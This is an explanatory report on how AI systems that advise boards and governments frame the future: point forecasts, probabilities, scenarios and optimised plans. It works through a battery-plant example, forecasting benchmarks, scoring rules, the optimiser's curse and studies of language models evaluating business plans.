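# How AI advisers should present the future to the organisations they counsel

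## The adviser, the decision and three ways to describe the future

An AI adviser is an AI system that an organisation consults on strategy but that does not make the decisions. Most run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. A company's board might ask one whether to buy a competitor, and a ministry might ask how a new payment scheme would affect reoffending. In both cases, the organisation has to commit money or authority before it can know the outcome.

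An adviser can give a forecast of what will happen, a plan for what to do, several accounts of what could happen, or a mix of these. This choice of form is called framing. It can change the course of a meeting even when the data and analysis are the same, because people tend to discuss what is on the page in front of them.

### What boards and ministries ask

Company directors have good reason to want help. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, points out that they serve part-time, meet only periodically and rely heavily on information that others present to them. Governments have a related problem. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching, more than once, four men from the same school settle a policy overnight in a room in Downing Street, and blames almost every policy failure on questions that nobody asked.

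Estimates of how many boards already use AI vary widely, depending on who runs the survey and who answers it. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) reports that 92% of directors had used it for board work in the previous six months. Nolen's *Board AI use rises* (2026) gives a figure of 82% among 104 directors of US public companies, up from 66% in September 2025. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that only 40% of directors use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) draws on company secretaries and in-house lawyers, and 71% of those at public companies did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings.

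Some of the spread probably comes from who asked the questions. OnBoard sells software to boards, and so does Diligent, which published Nolen's figures. The wording of the questions matters too, because a director who has put a market report through a chatbot has used AI for board work but might not think of that as oversight.

Most of the recorded use is for reading and preparation. About 30% of Nolen's directors had summarised board papers with AI, and some 45% had used it to prepare for discussions or compare their company with peers and markets. Recorded use for questions about the future is much rarer. Of the 61 public-company respondents who answered Deloitte's question about oversight, 8% (about five) knew of boards that had used AI for scenario analysis or stress tests, and 7% (about four) knew of its use for strategy. Since 72% were unsure, these shares are closer to minimums than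 to estimates. BriefGlance's *Boardroom Scenario Planning Overwhelmed as AI Adoption Lags*, a secondhand summary of a directors' survey, gives a similar figure of 10% for scenario planning.

Some organisations go further than the average. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to support its board, reportedly to plan agendas, analyse matters before high-level meetings and reduce human bias. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes this case, as well as a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor and a director at an acquisitive company who asks it to argue against every deal. Clients of Diligent have asked for an AI "futurist".

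The United Arab Emirates has given such a system a formal place in government. In June 2025, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies from January 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet launched a Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 specialised advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal and then make recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

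Elsewhere the practice is less formal and harder to see. In April 2025 a British defence minister told Parliament that officials may use approved language models for background research and editing, but that officials draft and approve ministers' letters and a minister signs them (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2025). In November 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the ministry also leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. Without a central record, the ministry cannot easily tell how much of a policy paper's picture of the future began as a model's output.

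### Advising and deciding

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts uses of AI by how much discretion an organisation grants the system, and compares the levels to stages of a career. At the analyst level, a system scans markets and summarises reports. At the associate level, it proposes options, scenarios and arguments within a frame set by people, and "advises but does not decide". At the unit manager level, it would adjust prices or move resources within fixed limits. At the chief executive level, it would take the company into a merger or a new market. An AI adviser works at the analyst and associate levels.

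According to the essay, organisations are likely to hand decisions over to AI where they can score the results often, contain or reverse mistakes, say in advance what a good result is, and hold somebody accountable. Trading met enough of these conditions for algorithms to take over quickly. A decision about a new factory meets few of them. The firm makes it once, waits years to learn whether it was right, and cannot recover the full cost if it was wrong. So AI is likely to remain an adviser on the largest questions for some time, even where its analysis is very good.

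The law also favours leaving decisions to people. One fund-services executive told Birchall that a director carries personal legal responsibility and a program cannot. There are marginal exceptions. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board in 2025. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, and SKAI remains as a pilot. The meeting that launched the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor also approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions, and Dubai Media Office does not specify which steps a minister must still take in person. In a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by the software firm Board Intelligence, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

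An adviser with no power to decide can still have a great deal of influence, partly through its framing. If a board sees one recommendation and approves it, the directors have legally made the decision, but most of the thinking happened before they met. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, 35% put over-reliance on AI outputs, and the weaker human judgement that follows, among their top three AI concerns.

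### Three forms of answer

*Can AI Do Strategy?* also ranks the questions that strategists ask by how much reasoning about cause and effect they require. The easiest is what will happen if present trends continue. The next is what will happen if the firm takes a familiar action, followed by what would happen if it tried something it has never done. The hardest is what new understanding of the business would make a desired future possible. None of the four is "what should we do?", and somebody has to supply a goal before an answer to any of them can lead to a recommendation.

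A forecast predicts what will happen. The simplest kind, the point forecast, gives a single value or outcome with no range or probability. The British Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit from its 2014 reform of probation. Gilbert reports that offences per reoffender then rose by 22%, and that ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million. A minister given only a figure like £10.4 billion cannot tell how far off it might be. A probability forecast gives the chance of each outcome. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if the organisation takes a given action or if a given event occurs, and it is usually more useful to someone with a choice to make.

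A probability is a number between 0 and 100% that expresses how strongly to expect something. For dice, it matches how often a result comes up over many rolls. Next decade's demand for batteries will happen only once, so a probability about it is a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance expects it about as much as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. No single outcome can prove that number wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen, but a long record of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is calibrated. For a calibrated forecaster, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. AI forecasters can build such a record on questions that resolve within months, but it is harder to know whether the record carries over to a ten-year question about one industry.

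An optimised plan is the course of action that scores highest under a stated model and goal. To produce it, an adviser needs a list of possible actions, a model that links each action to its results, and a rule for comparing the results. Any of the three can be wrong or incomplete, and readers can rarely tell which from the finished plan.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, offered as a possibility rather than a prediction. Advisers present scenarios in sets to explore what could happen and how the organisation would fare if it did. Scenarios don't need probabilities, so they suit what specialists call deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model. A manufacturer is in roughly that position with a new kind of battery that exists only in laboratories. Experts can describe what would follow if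 the battery worked, but may still disagree widely about the odds.

All three forms affect the option space, the courses of action that the decision-makers seriously consider. It leaves out possible actions that nobody mentions, however good, and those that everybody dismissed years ago. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports the view of the sociologist James Evans that strategy needs diverse perspectives and productive disagreement, and that a single recommendation provides neither. He thinks AI is most useful when it brings out the conflict inside an organisation.

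### One battery maker, three answers

Suppose a battery company has to decide whether to build a new plant. It can build the full plant now, build half of it with room to expand, or wait. Its future depends on whether demand is high, medium or low. The adviser puts the chances at 50%, 30% and 20%, and estimates the payoffs below, in millions, with losses as negative numbers.

| | High demand (50%) | Medium demand (30%) | Low demand (20%) |
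|---|---|---|---|
| Full plant | 300 | 50 | −250 |
| Half plant, room to expand | 180 | 60 | −80 |
| Wait | 60 | 20 | 0 |

In the table, the full plant pays most if demand is high, the half plant is slightly ahead if demand is medium, and waiting is the only choice that avoids a loss if demand is low. So the company cannot rule out any of the three without some view about the odds or how much risk it can bear.

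In a point forecast, the adviser would say only that demand will be high. That is the most likely of the three outcomes, but by the adviser's own numbers it has a 50% chance of being wrong. A probability forecast would give the chances of all three outcomes. A conditional forecast would state that if the company builds the full plant, it has a 50% chance of making 300 million, a 30% chance of making 50 million and a 20% chance of losing 250 million. A board that reads the point forecast will probably discuss how fast to build, while the conditional forecast is more likely to prompt someone to ask whether the company could survive the loss.

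An optimised plan would turn one row of the table into instructions, with a date for securing the site, an order for machinery and a hiring schedule. The choice of row depends on the goal. The adviser could rank the rows by expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by the probabilities, or by regret, which is how far each might fall short of the best choice for the demand that arrives. A firm with large reserves and a firm one bad year from bankruptcy could reasonably want different rules. The plan is the easiest of the answers to act on, but the people in the meeting may never discuss the other rows, and the 20% chance of low demand may appear only in an appendix.

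The same table can be presented as three scenarios, each a short history. In one, carmakers switch to electric models faster than they had announced, a full plant sells everything it makes, and a half plant earns well but less. In another, sales grow steadily, and the half plant does a little better than the full one. In the third, a rival's cheaper battery takes the bottom of the market; the full plant stands partly idle and loses 250 million, while the firm that waited has lost nothing. The table holds only results, so the adviser has to add the causes, which give the board something to watch for, such as carmakers' orders or the price of a rival's cells. The stories leave out the odds. Low demand gets as much space as high demand, although the adviser considers it less than half as likely. An adviser could print the percentages beside the stories, but the answer would then mix two forms.

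### Two worries about the answer

The first worry is that advice narrows the options a board considers. The battery maker's table has three rows because somebody listed three options. The company might also rent capacity from a competitor, ask a carmaker to share the cost, or license its design and build nothing. If the adviser starts from the table, the board will probably debate only those three options, and an optimised plan can reduce the debate to whether to approve one of them. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand. AI can also have the opposite effect. The director who has it argue against every acquisition is using it to keep an alternative in view, even if that alternative is only to walk away.

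The second worry is that advice brings about what it describes. A performative forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts because people act on it. Suppose the adviser predicts high demand and the company builds the full plant. The extra supply lowers the price of batteries, carmakers bring out cheaper models, and demand rises partly because of the prediction. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. If five competitors consult similar systems, get the same forecast and all build full plants, they may produce far more than the market can take. Each company could then end up in the low-demand column, losing 250 million partly because of the forecast of high demand. Some forecasts, which mathematicians call fixed points, would stay correct after everyone had heard them and reacted, but an adviser that looks only at past demand won't reliably produce one.

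## Forecasts: single numbers and probabilities

If a board asks "Will demand for batteries be high?", nobody can forecast the answer without a definition of "high". Two people could look at the same sales figures in five years and disagree about whether demand was high.

### From a vague question to a number

An AI forecasting system, or the person using it, starts by rewriting the question to include a threshold, a date and a source for settling it. The battery maker might ask whether European carmakers will buy more than a stated quantity of cells in 2030, according to a named industry body. This question is narrower than the original. The company cares about whether its own plant will be profitable, and carmakers could buy plenty of cells from other suppliers.

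In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes one such run. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he wanted to know its chances. To make the question more precise, he asked FutureSearch, a company with an AI forecasting system, how likely it was that colds would become half as common in the US by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (separate runs of a model that each research part of the problem) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources.

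It explained that treatments would have to work against more than 200 viruses, trials and approval would have to finish in time, and people would have to keep using sprays or air cleaners against a mild illness. The US also doesn't routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to settle the question even if the project succeeded. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. The answers are close, but forecasters who rely on the same sources can make the same mistake.

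Once the question is fixed, a careful forecaster looks for a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. In a spring 2026 tournament that Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran for AI systems, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No. For someone who knew nothing else about a question, a good starting forecast would have been about a 33% chance of Yes. For a new factory, the base rate might be the share of comparable plants that sold most of their planned output within three years. Choosing the comparison takes judgement, because that share may be much lower for plants built by newcomers than for all battery plants.

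AI's main advantage in forecasting may be doing full analyses quickly. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that human forecasters often fall back on judgement because such analyses would take too long, while a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with Preseen, whose system has read Amharic election results from PDFs and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He also finds that such systems cannot open some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes misapply probability.

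The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number. Metaculus's own bots follow a simpler procedure. Their prompt has the model note how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then briefly describe one scenario in which the answer is No and another in which it is Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combined answer.

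Suppose the five runs give 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 45%. The median is 18%, and the stray 45% hardly affects it. Taking the median removes some of the random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct an error they all share.

De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A good report would give the exact question, the base rate, the evidence for departing from that rate, and the new information that would change the estimate. The spread between runs is worth including, but it can mislead, since five runs that all answer 50% agree perfectly yet give the board almost no guidance.

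### What a point forecast leaves out

In the battery maker's table, the chances of high, medium and low demand were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the full plant had the highest average payoff, at 115 million against 92 million for the half plant. If the chances were 40%, 30% and 30% instead, high demand would still be the most likely outcome, so the point forecast would stay the same. But the half plant would earn more on average than the full plant, at 66 million against 60 million. A board that had only the point forecast could not tell these two situations apart.

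A forecast of 12% market growth doesn't show whether the likely range is 10% to 14% or runs from a slump to a boom. Central banks often draw such ranges as fan charts.

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The table shows how a forecaster scores by giving the same answer to ten questions when seven of the events occur.

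| Answer to all ten questions | Score for each of the seven events that happen | Score for each of the three that don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100%, or a flat "yes" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who always says "yes" and is right seven times out of ten still scores worse than one who always says 50%. A point forecast fares roughly the same way when someone grades it as if it were certain.

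The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so an honest report gives the best expected score as long as the forecaster cannot influence the event. The second term reflects how unpredictable the event is, so raw scores on easy and hard questions are not comparable.

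Calibration is only part of accuracy. The forecaster who answered 70% ten times was perfectly calibrated, but did not indicate which three events would not happen.

### How accurate the systems are now

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. A test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, meaning that if they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The tests therefore found no clear difference between these systems and the superforecasters,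 but they don't prove that the systems are equally accurate.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports the scores on ForecastBench's more readable index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster would get the same score by giving a 68.9% chance to every event on a list and seeing them all happen. This is much better than guessing, but a board should still expect plenty of surprises.

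The comparison uses superforecasters' answers from July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement within days. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs, and teams tend to beat individuals. The company also dislikes the questions, because its clients don't ask things like whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives its entrants these prices, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation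 of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

To see what those prices contribute, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in August's *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market price on resolved market questions. The price significantly outperformed 442 entries, and no entry did significantly better than the price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The price used in scoring was ten days newer and slightly more accurate than the one entrants saw, though Dominus describes them as the same, so the test was a little harder than that description suggests. A simpler count against the older price is more favourable to the entries, but 204 of 273 on the leaderboard still did no better than a forecast that copied that price.

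Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Because others had singled out both before the analysis began, Dominus also tested them without the correction, and each then looked slightly better than the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The superforecasters had also seen the market's prices.

This matters for strategy because no market quotes a price on whether one company's plant will stand half idle in 2030. On market questions, ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 when the prompt included the market price and 51.5 when it didn't, barely above the 50 an uninformed forecast would score. Those models lack the tournament entries' research tools, so a system like Cassi's would probably show a smaller drop. A company should still test its adviser on questions that have no price to copy.

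FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament series, has a more recent human baseline. Each season, hand-picked professionals forecast part of the question set, and their answers are hidden from the bots (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20.03 points behind (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus).

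When a yes-or-no question resolves as Yes, the score in points is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). A deficit of 20 points means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 49% when the professionals gave it 60%. With a deficit of 0.26 points, the bots would have given it 59.8%. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so adding forecasts does not help if most of the added ones are weak.

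Good Judgment's July article cited the large margin by which Metaculus's professionals always beat AI systems. That margin has now disappeared, with both sides answering the same questions in the same season. For questions that resolve within a few months, organisations can reasonably treat the best AI systems as equal to the best people, and far cheaper.

### Does the skill carry over to strategy?

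The answers to a board's questions usually depend on what the board does. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasting first among the abilities that AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate. Conditional forecasts are harder to check, because those for the options the battery maker rejects will never resolve. They are also easy to get wrong. For example, companies that build full plants may do so because they already have orders, so their success is weak evidence of how a company without orders would do.

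Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested something closer to a business decision. They used 30 US technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so no model could have memorised the result. The forecasters saw only anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which would raise more. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

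The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best investor reached 0.45 and the managers together reached 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, while the best investor managed 67% according to the results section, or roughly 60% according to the introduction. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are a small sample of the profession.

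The managers did better on a measure that an investor might care about more. The projects raised between $10 and about $480,000, so most of the value lay in spotting a few winners. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. Several models did about as well as the managers. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. This is slight evidence against combining superforecasters with AI, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) recommends, although merging two finished rankings is a poor substitute for people and machines working together.

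The tournament is good evidence that language models can screen proposals, but weaker evidence that they can forecast how a battery plant will perform. Kickstarter backers decided each result within weeks, before competitors had time to respond, and the forecasters did not have to build anything. The models also ranked the projects without giving probabilities, so the results don't show whether they were calibrated.

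The record of human forecasters is a reason for caution about longer-range questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of people's predictions about AI and found that most had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. It had reached 94% by September.

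Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP so far, and some predictions overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures in AI 2027, their own fast-moving scenario, had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the misses that Todd counted come from a single trend, so they are closer to one big mistake than to dozens of independent ones. But a company's strategy often depends on one trend too, and the superforecasters misjudged this one despite a good record on unrelated short questions.

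### Where forecasts break

Errors grow over long horizons because the outcome usually depends on several steps. If a project has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, the project has a 41% chance overall. If the true figure for each step is 90%, the overall chance is 66%. An error of ten percentage points at each step therefore produces an overall error of 25 points, which the forecaster may not discover for 15 years.

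Unprecedented events have no obvious base rate. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Good calibration on average is only limited reassurance about forecasts of such events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Csaszar and colleagues also set out the case of some strategy scholars, who argue that original strategies come from a new theory of how a business could work, and that data about existing businesses cannot supply one.

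A forecasting system can also give an excellent answer to the wrong question. The battery maker could get well-calibrated numbers on demand and never ask whether a supplier might lose its export licence. FutureSearch's system did suggest follow-up questions to Alexander, but they stayed close to the original, such as one about a smaller reduction in colds by an earlier date. Harford points out that when people make a forecast together, much of the benefit comes from the thinking it requires. A director who receives only the number misses that thinking, during which someone might have asked about the supplier.

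### Words for probability

Advice often contains no numbers, and language models readily write phrases like "a real possibility". Intelligence agencies learned long ago that such phrases convey likelihood poorly. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

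The agencies now tie words to probability ranges. Under the US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, "unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. On the British scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25–35% and "likely" roughly 55–75%. The British scale leaves gaps between the bands so that analysts don't argue over a percentage point.

Even a standard scale can mislead a board. The battery maker's 20% chance of low demand would count as "highly unlikely" on the British scale, and directors who read those words might overlook a one-in-five chance of losing 250 million. An adviser should probably print the number beside the words, although numbers can imply too much precision. The gap between FutureSearch's 7% and Preseen's 8.8% is probably too small to count as a disagreement, because neither system could plausibly estimate the chance of halving colds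 to within two percentage points.

### The case for asking for a forecast first

The best reason to start with a forecast is that people can check it. Harford notes that experts and language models are both good at explaining why they were right. A probability with a date attached makes that harder. An optimised plan is harder to check because it can fail through bad luck or succeed despite bad reasoning. A scenario isn't meant as a prediction, so its failure to come true proves little. People can score a set of probability forecasts against what happened, and developers can even train a model on questions that have already resolved.

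Before it commits to a plant, the battery maker could ask its adviser for fifty forecasts about the next year in its industry, such as cell prices, carmakers' orders and the opening dates of rival factories. Its sales managers could answer the same questions without seeing the adviser's numbers. A third set should come from a simple rule, such as assuming next quarter's price will equal this quarter's, because the ForecastBench results show how easily a system can look skilled while adding nothing to a number it already had.

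Fifty forecasts would cost about $400 at the price Alexander paid, whereas he estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks. The directors would learn from the score whether the adviser understands their market as it is now, though a good score would not validate a forecast for 2035. They would see a bad score before they signed for the site.

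## Optimised plans and their alternatives

Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the adviser has to choose which actions to compare and how to value their results before it can recommend what the battery maker should build. People can disagree about both choices, although the final ranking is arithmetic.

### From beliefs to one recommendation

The full plant has the highest expected value, at 0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × (−250) = 115 million. The half plant comes to 92 million and waiting to 36 million.

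Each percentage point of probability moved from high demand to low demand reduces the full plant's expected value by 5.5 million, but the half plant's by only 2.6 million. The full plant's lead of 23 million therefore disappears after about eight points, when the chances are 42%, 30% and 28%. Hardly anyone can tell whether the chance of a one-off event several years away is 20% or 28%.

Expected value also gives a loss of 250 million the same weight as a gain of 250 million, which is wrong for a company that the loss would bankrupt. One alternative is to compare the choices by regret, which is how far each one falls short of the best choice for the demand that actually occurs.

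| Regret, in millions | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plant | 0 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| Half plant, room to expand | 120 | 0 | 80 | 120 |
| Wait | 240 | 40 | 0 | 240 |

A board that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should build the half plant, while one that cares only about the worst payoff should wait. Each of the three choices is therefore best under one sensible rule. An adviser that presents only the winning choice has also chosen the rule, and the directors may not realise that other rules were available.

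Regret also sets an upper limit on what more information is worth to the board. The full plant's regret, weighted by the probabilities, averages 53 million. A company that maximises expected value should pay no more than that to learn the level of demand before it commits, and a market study that only reduces the uncertainty is worth less.

### The optimiser's curse

The payoffs in the battery table are estimates. Suppose an adviser assesses ten plans that are each truly worth 100 million. Its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 million, so about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120 million. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 131 million. The adviser is as likely to underestimate a plan as to overestimate it, but it has usually overestimated the plan it ranks first. A company that always picks that plan will therefore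 get less than the estimate on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook calculation for options of equal worth, in which the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with 30. With 100 plans, the best-looking one in the example would appear to be worth about 150 million.

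Real plans differ in value, so a wider search also finds better ones. The last two columns below are based on assumed true values with a mean of 100 million and a standard deviation of 10 million.

| Plans screened | Apparent value of the winner, if all plans are worth 100 | Apparent value of the winner, if plans differ | True value of that winner, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 131 | 134 | 107 |
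| 100 | 150 | 156 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 172 | 114 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 186 | 117 |

Going from ten plans to 10,000 adds about 10 million in real value and about 52 million in apparent value. A planning department that compares four proposals has a mild form of the same problem. An AI adviser can quickly write and score thousands of plans, so its winning plan can be slightly better than the department's but have a far more exaggerated value. The table's figures are based on independent errors. Many of the 10,000 plans would be variations on one idea, so the exaggeration would probably grow more slowly, but a single bad assumption could also lift a whole group of related plans to the top.

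The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. The revised value is the average plus *k* times (the estimate minus the average), where *k* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the standard deviation is 10 for the true values and 20 for the errors, *k* is 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2, and an estimate of 172 million becomes 114 million.

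If all the estimates are equally uncertain, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, and the company gets a more realistic budget for the same plan. If some are more uncertain than others, the order can change. Suppose an adviser values a copy of an existing factory at 135 million with a typical error of 5 million, and an untried design at 150 million with a typical error of 20 million. After shrinkage, the estimates are 128 million for the copy and 110 million for the untried design.

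A commenter on the essay objected that it isn't obvious what average and spread to assume. A company with a long record can compare what past projects earned with what their business cases promised. Otherwise, the adviser can estimate both from the plans themselves. If the estimates across all the plans have a variance of 500, and errors account for 400 of it, the true values have a variance of 100. Statisticians call this kind of approach hierarchical modelling. Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from 2007 both use it, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the 2007 paper.

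The optimiser's curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant found a mistake in their simulation.

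### How well language models judge plans

How much an adviser should shrink its estimates depends on how good its judgement is. Early language models were poor judges of business plans if asked only once. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, used 60 business models written by AI and 60 from a competition. They showed pairs of these business models to language models, asked which was more likely to succeed, and then asked again with the order reversed.

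When the order of the options was reversed, the share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 to 80.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*. Random choices would match half the time, so at its worst GPT-3.5 must often have been choosing by position on the page.

Combining many AI evaluations helped a great deal. When Doshi and colleagues pooled answers from several AI models, prompts and assigned roles, the resulting ranking of business models had a correlation of about 0.67 with that of human experts. The pooled AI's top choice matched the experts' in five of ten industries in one study and four of ten in the other. Random guesses would match in one or two, because each industry had six business models. Most of the improvement came from the number of evaluations, and their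 variety added a little more.

Pooling also reduces the optimiser's curse, but only for errors that vary from run to run. If all of the 20 million error in the earlier example varied in this way, averaging 16 runs would cut it to 5 million, and the best-looking of 100 equal plans would appear to be worth 113 million instead of 150 million. If half the variance came from errors common to every run, that plan would still appear to be worth 137 million.

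Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could write plans in addition to judging them. They took ten applications to a European start-up accelerator and gave GPT-3.5 only the entrepreneurs' descriptions of the problem they wanted to solve, and it wrote the rest of each plan. Then 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans without knowing which ones came from AI. They scored the AI's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher on average and were five percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The advantage came from the five applications the accelerator had rejected. The AI did about as well as the entrepreneurs on the five accepted applications.

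In a second study, a language model scored 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the judges, who were venture capitalists and angel investors. Agreement was strongest on the plans' financials, at 0.57, and weakest on how innovative they were, at 0.21. The weak agreement on innovation could be a problem for a company that wants an original strategy, although some of the gap may come from judges disagreeing with one another about what counts as innovative.

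These results come from models long since replaced, and both papers used human opinion as the standard, but a plan can appeal to investors and still fail. The Kickstarter tournament described earlier used newer models and compared their rankings with the money that projects raised.

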